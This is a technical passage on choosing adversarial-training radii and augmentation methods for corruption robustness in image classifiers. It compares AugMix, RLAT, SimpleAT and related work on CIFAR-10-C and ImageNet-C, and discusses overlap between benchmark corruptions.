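AugMix's lead may depend partly on the choice of test. Its designers left out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (erasing a patch of the image) to avoid overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions. Rusak and colleagues point out that some overlap may remain, since posterised images look rather like JPEG-compressed ones.

The problem goes further than JPEG compression. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with one type of augmentation each and tested them on motion blur. None of the augmentations was a blur, but networks trained with geometric augmentations did much better than the baseline, while networks trained with colour changes did not. The geometric augmentations overlay shifted copies of an image, which looks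 like motion blur.

To measure such similarity, Mintun and colleagues represent each transformation t by f(t), the average change it makes to the features in a classifier's last hidden layer. They then find the sampled augmentation closest to the average corruption:

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\;\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert_2$$

Here A is a set of 100,000 sampled augmentations, and c is a random instance of the corruption. The closest sample is used instead of the average augmentation because a few similar images are enough. When impulse noise and motion blur were mixed in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained impulse noise.

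They then trained on all 512 subsets of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, a smaller distance correlated with a lower error (rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was an exception. AugMix, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to patches of an image, followed the same general trend.

Mintun and colleagues also built a second benchmark, CIFAR-10-C̄, from corruptions that are far from the original fifteen by this measure. Augmentations designed for robustness did significantly worse on it, though some still beat the baseline.

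This weakens the case for AugMix over adversarial training, which does not require guessing what the corruptions will look like. But it does not show that L2 training would do better than AugMix on the new corruptions, because Kireev and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks only on the original benchmark. Their ImageNet-100 results give a little evidence from another kind of shift. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings and other renditions, AugMix scored 31.5%, while ordinary and L2 training both scored 33.2%.

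### SimpleAT

*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (Liu, 2023) reports a much better result for small-radius training. A ResNet-18 trained with the paper's method, SimpleAT, at an L-infinity radius of 2/255 reached 87.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 94.0% on clean images. The CIFAR-10-C result is 3.1 points above RLAT's 84.1%. Liu reports this gain as 3.69%, which is a relative figure, but gives 2.7% in the introduction.

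The gain is weak evidence about the effect of the radius because SimpleAT also replaces cross-entropy with a rescaled square loss, uses a learning rate that rises and then falls once, averages the network's weights, and adds an augmentation scheme called IDBH. The scores for the other methods match those of Kireev and colleagues, whose adversarially trained networks were trained with only flips and crops as augmentation. Liu's comparison leaves out their AugMix results. AugMix with L-infinity training scored 87.8%, slightly more than SimpleAT, and AugMix alone was less than a point behind it.

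IDBH may also overlap with the test corruptions. It consists of CropShift, ColorShape and random erasing. Liu treats random erasing as nearly the same as Cutout, which AugMix excludes. ColorShape is the greater concern, because colour operations often change brightness and contrast. Liu takes its settings from earlier work and, unlike Kireev and colleagues, does not describe removing operations that resemble the test corruptions.

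Such an overlap could explain nearly all of SimpleAT's lead, because RLAT's average would rise by 2.7 points if colour augmentation raised its low scores on contrast and fog to 90%. Scores for each corruption, or a run with only flips and crops, would show whether it does.

In *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2022) apply the worst-case search to the augmentation itself. They search for the parameters of an image-to-image network that make the altered image hardest to classify. They report better results than earlier methods on CIFAR-10-C and more resistance to attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The search can produce much larger and more varied changes than an L2 ball of radius 0.1 allows.

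### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent augmentation methods score well above any result from small-radius adversarial training. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Its method adds images generated by a diffusion model to the training data, applies style transfer to some of them, and combines this with TrivialAugment, which makes random geometric and colour changes. The paper compares this method with others including AugMix, DeepAugment and several kinds of noise, but not with adversarial training.

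The score is not directly comparable with the 89.6% for AugMix combined with the consistency loss and RLAT, because Siedel and colleagues used different networks and a pool of a million synthetic images. They say TrivialAugment also uses the same operations as AutoAugment, which include contrast according to Mintun and colleagues.

Siedel and colleagues report that NoisyMix leads RobustBench's corruption rankings for CIFAR. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its consistency loss with noise and with blends of different training images. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) also adds noise to AugMix. Adding impulse noise lowered the average corruption error from 62.4 to 61.6, but impulse noise is also one of the fifteen test corruptions.

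*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* compares adversarially trained networks only with one another on CIFAR-10-C, where its own method beats standard adversarial training by 0.57%. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) describes RobustAugMix, which replaces one of the two augmented images in AugMix's consistency loss with an adversarial one. The network learns to classify only the clean images, while the consistency loss encourages similar predictions for the augmented and adversarial versions. Earlier work on X-ray images found that this method improved clean accuracy and kept the network robust to noise, but somewhat reduced adversarial accuracy.

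No comparison from 2025 or 2026 seems to include a network adversarially trained at a small radius chosen for corruptions. The latest direct evidence on how such training compares with augmentation therefore comes from Kireev and colleagues' 2022 paper, along with Liu's less controlled result from 2023.

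## How to choose the settings

The best radius depends on the dataset and the corruption, so users have to run a sweep on their own data and score each radius on the corruptions they expect. In the sweeps by Kireev and colleagues, the best L-infinity radius on CIFAR-10 was 20 times the best one on ImageNet-100, and the best L2 radius for individual CIFAR-10 corruptions ranged from zero to 0.5.

### A selection procedure

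Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions that occur with their real-world frequencies. Benchmark averages replace those frequencies with equal weights. A user who knows roughly what the camera will see can put the frequencies back:

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\;\sum_{c,s} w_{c,s}\,A_{c,s}(\varepsilon)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad A_{\text{clean}}(\varepsilon)\ge a_{\min}$$

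Here A_{c,s}(ε) is the accuracy, on corruption c at severity s, of a network trained at radius ε. The weight w_{c,s} is the share of corrupted images that the user expects to have corruption c at severity s, and the weights add up to 1. The lowest clean accuracy the user will accept is a_min.

1. List the expected corruptions and estimate their weights, by severity if possible.
2. Set the floor for clean accuracy before seeing any results.
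3. Train an ordinary network and at least one with strong augmentation, such as AugMix with its consistency loss.
4. Train at L2 radii on a roughly logarithmic grid. For 32 by 32 images, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 would do.
5. If the best radius is at the edge of the grid, widen the grid and continue.
6. Compare the networks on validation corruptions, and leave the test corruptions alone.
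7. Retrain the two or three leading settings with several random seeds, then run the test once.

One norm is enough for a first search, because L2 and L-infinity training give similar results at their best radii. If augmentation alone beats adversarial training at every radius, it is worth repeating the sweep with augmentation added, since the best radius may change.

The choice of method can depend on the minimum clean accuracy required. On CIFAR-10, Kireev and colleagues' best L2 network has 93.6% clean accuracy, and the network trained with noise on half the images has 93.2%. Both would meet a minimum of 93%, but a minimum of 94% would exclude them and leave AdvProp and AugMix.

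*From Snow to Rain* (2026), which compares traffic-sign classifiers trained on modelled snow and rain, gives a reason to weight severities separately. Training at severity 2 gave better calibration and generalised better to mild corruption, while training at severity 5 gave more robustness to extreme distortion. The study covers one dataset and varies the severity of the weather, not an adversarial radius, but L2 training on ImageNet-100 showed a similar trade-off between mild and severe corruption.

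Differences between neighbouring radii are small enough that variation between seeds can hide them. If other settings vary as much as RLAT did on CIFAR-10, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.16 points. Three seeds per radius could not reliably separate L2 radii of 0.1 and 0.15, whose scores differ by 0.1 points. In a tie like this, the smaller radius is better because it usually reduces clean accuracy less. A weighted score that depends mostly on one or two corruptions will probably vary more between seeds than an average over fifteen.

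### An example with fog and noise

Suppose a camera's degraded images all have either fog or Gaussian noise. The first two columns below are the accuracies, in per cent, that Kireev and colleagues published for CIFAR-10-C. The other columns are weighted averages of those two.

| Training | Fog | Gaussian noise | 50% fog | 80% fog | 90% fog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 88.5 | 47.1 | 67.8 | 80.2 | 84.4 |
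| L2, 0.01 | 86.7 | 59.6 | 73.2 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| L2, 0.05 | 80.8 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 80.3 |
| L2, 0.1 | 77.5 | 83.4 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 78.1 |
| L2, 0.2 | 71.5 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 74.2 | 72.9 |
| AdvProp | 88.2 | 77.0 | 82.6 | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| Noise on half the images | 78.7 | 90.8 | 84.8 | 81.1 | 79.9 |

With equal weights, the best L2 radius is 0.1, which gives 80.5% accuracy. It stays best as long as fog makes up between about 28% and 68% of the images, so a rough estimate of the weights is often good enough. With 80% fog, the best radius is 0.01, at 81.3%. Ordinary training beats every radius once fog reaches about 87%. With 90% fog, its accuracy is 84.4%, more than six points higher than with a radius of 0.1.

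At 80% fog, the best radius is the smallest nonzero one in the grid, so the rule about edges applies and the next step would be to try 0.002 and 0.005. At 90% fog, ordinary training beats a radius of 0.01 by only 0.4 points, which is too small a difference to judge from single runs.

The last two rows show why the comparison should include the other baselines. AdvProp beats every L2 radius at all three weightings, and it beats ordinary training unless fog makes up about 99% of the images. Training with noise on half the images does best at equal weights, partly because it trains directly on one of the two corruptions.

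These figures illustrate the method for one small network on CIFAR-10. The percentages at which the best radius changes are not a general rule.

### Selection on validation corruptions

Kireev and colleagues first chose their radii using the fifteen test corruptions, as the AugMix, AdvProp and ANT papers had done for their own settings. They then repeated the search on the four validation corruptions for L2, L-infinity and RLAT training on both datasets. Only the L-infinity radius for ImageNet-100 changed, and this did not affect test accuracy.

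This is good evidence that selection on the test set did not inflate their scores much. They chose only one number, from a short list, so they had little room to overfit. It is weaker evidence that the same radii would suit unfamiliar corruptions, because each validation corruption comes from the same family as some of the test corruptions. Mintun and colleagues would not expect the validation set to work well for this purpose, since its corruptions look too much like those in ImageNet-C. They recommend treating corruptions like any other small dataset and splitting them into dissimilar validation and test sets.

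Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how much two corruptions duplicate each other. They trained one network on each corruption and checked whether it also did better on the other:

$$O_{1,2}=\max\left\{0,\;\frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{(1)}-R_2}{R_2^{(2)}-R_2}+\frac{R_1^{(2)}-R_1}{R_1^{(1)}-R_1}\right)\right\}$$

R_c is an ordinary network's accuracy on corruption c divided by its clean accuracy, and R_c^{(k)} is the same ratio for a network trained on corruption k. The score for two corruptions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if training on either one does not help with the other. On ImageNet-100, the noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped a good deal.

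*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories by their overlap, then tested 21 networks on all of them. The networks' robustness to two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 if the corruptions shared a category and 0.10 if they did not. A network's score on speckle noise is therefore a good guide to its score on Gaussian noise but a very poor guide to its score on fog.

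Overlap also affects the choice of radius. Laugros and colleagues single out eight ImageNet-C corruptions that overlap most with the rest: the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation. Splitting Kireev and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C scores in the same way gives these averages, in per cent:

| L2 radius | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 66.8 | 83.9 |
| 0.01 | 72.4 | 84.4 |
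| 0.05 | 79.8 | 84.4 |
| 0.1 | 83.4 | 83.4 |
| 0.2 | 84.4 | 81.1 |
| 0.5 | 82.9 | 75.4 |

All of the average gain at a radius of 0.1 comes from the eight overlapping corruptions. For the other seven, a radius of 0.05 or less works best, but the gain is only half a point.

Two of the four validation corruptions, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, belong with the eight. The other two are spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens, and saturation, which changes colour strength. Neither reduces contrast across the whole image as fog does, so the validation set could easily miss the worst side effect of adversarial training. Anyone who expects haze should add a low-contrast corruption to the set.

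If you tune the settings on the four validation corruptions, an average over all nineteen, such as the one in *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, is no longer an independent test, because it includes those four.

### Dissimilar corruptions and real photographs

Mintun and colleagues' second benchmark is a harder test. They built 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like the originals, and set the severities so that a network with default augmentation does about equally well on both sets. The table gives their average errors in per cent.

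| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C̄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 17.0 | 23.8 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is more than four points better on Mintun and colleagues' new set of corruptions, where Patch Gaussian loses nearly all its advantage over default augmentation. Mintun and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks. Much of the gain from L2 training also comes from noise corruptions, so it could shrink in the same way. A sweep scored on the new set would show whether it does.

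Laugros and colleagues found two simple corruptions that ImageNet-C does not cover at all, one that masks the edges of the image and one that hides a square inside it. They tested four networks that are robust to ImageNet-C, and three did worse than an ordinary network on both corruptions.

Researchers disagree about how well synthetic corruptions predict performance on real photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found no synthetic corruption that correlated highly with every natural shift it tested, but *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) concluded that ImageNet-C tracks performance on real-world corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because robustness may carry over only when the synthetic and real corruptions look alike.

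Sets of synthetic corruptions predict robustness on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, somewhat better when they cover more categories. Laugros and colleagues compared sets of six corruptions and found an average correlation of 0.69 for sets drawn from two categories and 0.75 for sets with one corruption from each of the six categories. A user who can test only a few corruptions should therefore add new kinds of corruption before adding a third type of noise.

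The best final test is a labelled sample of degraded photographs from the camera the system will use, in the file format it will receive. Saikia and colleagues ran a similar test with traffic photographs taken in bad weather, but not for adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues note that all their methods could do better on ImageNet-R and similar datasets if the settings were chosen using the target data.

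### Moving to another dataset

One shortcut is to rescale a published radius by image size or by corruption size. Scaling by image size would turn the best CIFAR-10 radius of 0.1 into 0.7 at 224 by 224 pixels. Scaling by corruption size would give about 1.9, because *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness* (2023) puts the mean L2 length of ImageNet-C's most severe Gaussian noise at 99.3, compared with 5.34 on CIFAR-10-C.

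The best L2 radius that Kireev and colleagues found on ImageNet-100 was 0.05. The two shortcuts give radii 14 and 37 times as large, and neither correctly predicts the direction of the change. The 2023 benchmark also shows that length is a poor measure of difficulty. Its noisy images had a mean length of only 58.8 but lowered accuracy more than ImageNet-C's noisy images did.

RLAT still requires choosing a radius. The RLAT models that Kireev and colleagues released use 0.08 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet-100.

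A radius that works well for one task can be too large for another. The best L-infinity radius for CIFAR-10-C was 1/255. *FrameShield* (2025) trains a detector of unusual events in video, and its training was unstable at L-infinity radii of 1/255 and 2/255, with poor results even on clean video, so it used 0.5/255. *FrameShield* also reports that raising the radius gradually during training brought no significant improvement over a fixed one.

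Pixel scaling can also lead to the wrong radius. A radius of 0.1 for pixel values between 0 and 1 is equivalent to 25.5 for values between 0 and 255. Many training programs also subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation s, which turns a perturbation δ into δ/s. If s is 0.25 and the program applies a radius of 0.1 after this step, the radius on the original pixel scale is 0.025. If s differs between channels, the L2 ball also changes shape. It is safest to perturb the image first and normalise it inside the network.

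### When attacks matter too

A user who also expects attacks cannot choose the radius by corruption accuracy, because the radius has to cover what the attacker can do, which depends partly on whether anyone looks at the images. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people noticed the perturbations most of the time at 4/255 or more, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. If human operators would notice and reject such images, a radius below 4/255 may be enough. In a fully automatic system, nobody sees the images, so visible perturbations are no less useful to the attacker.

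After choosing a radius to match the threat, the user should measure how much training at that radius lowers accuracy on corruptions. For Kireev and colleagues' ResNet-18, training at the benchmark L2 radius of 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowers average accuracy on corruptions by 4 points and accuracy on fog by 16. Theory can't replace this measurement, since Wang and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations can help or harm under a shift in the data, depending on the conditions.

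*Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports the right measurements for a model trained at an L-infinity radius of 0.03: clean error, ImageNet-C error and error under a 40-step attack. However, it covers only that radius, and no work from 2025 or 2026 seems to test several radii while measuring error under both attacks and corruptions.

Even at a fixed radius, the training method affects the balance between clean accuracy and robustness to attacks. In *SORA*'s comparison at 8/255, a fast method called ATAS had 87.3% clean accuracy and 41.9% accuracy under a ten-step attack, while the paper's own method had 79.9% and 48.6%. ATAS might therefore do better on corruptions, but it protects less well against attacks. A fair comparison of such methods would test them all at the threat radius with a strong attack such as AutoAttack.

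RobustAugMix, which *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* describes, builds the compromise into the loss:

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(g(x)),\,f_\theta(x+\delta^{*})\big)$$

Here g(x) is an AugMix copy of the image and δ* is the worst perturbation the attack finds. The threat determines the size of δ*, so the user only has to tune λ, the weight on consistent predictions. A sensible way to tune it is to set minimums for clean and adversarial accuracy, then pick the λ that meets both and has the best weighted score on the validation corruptions.
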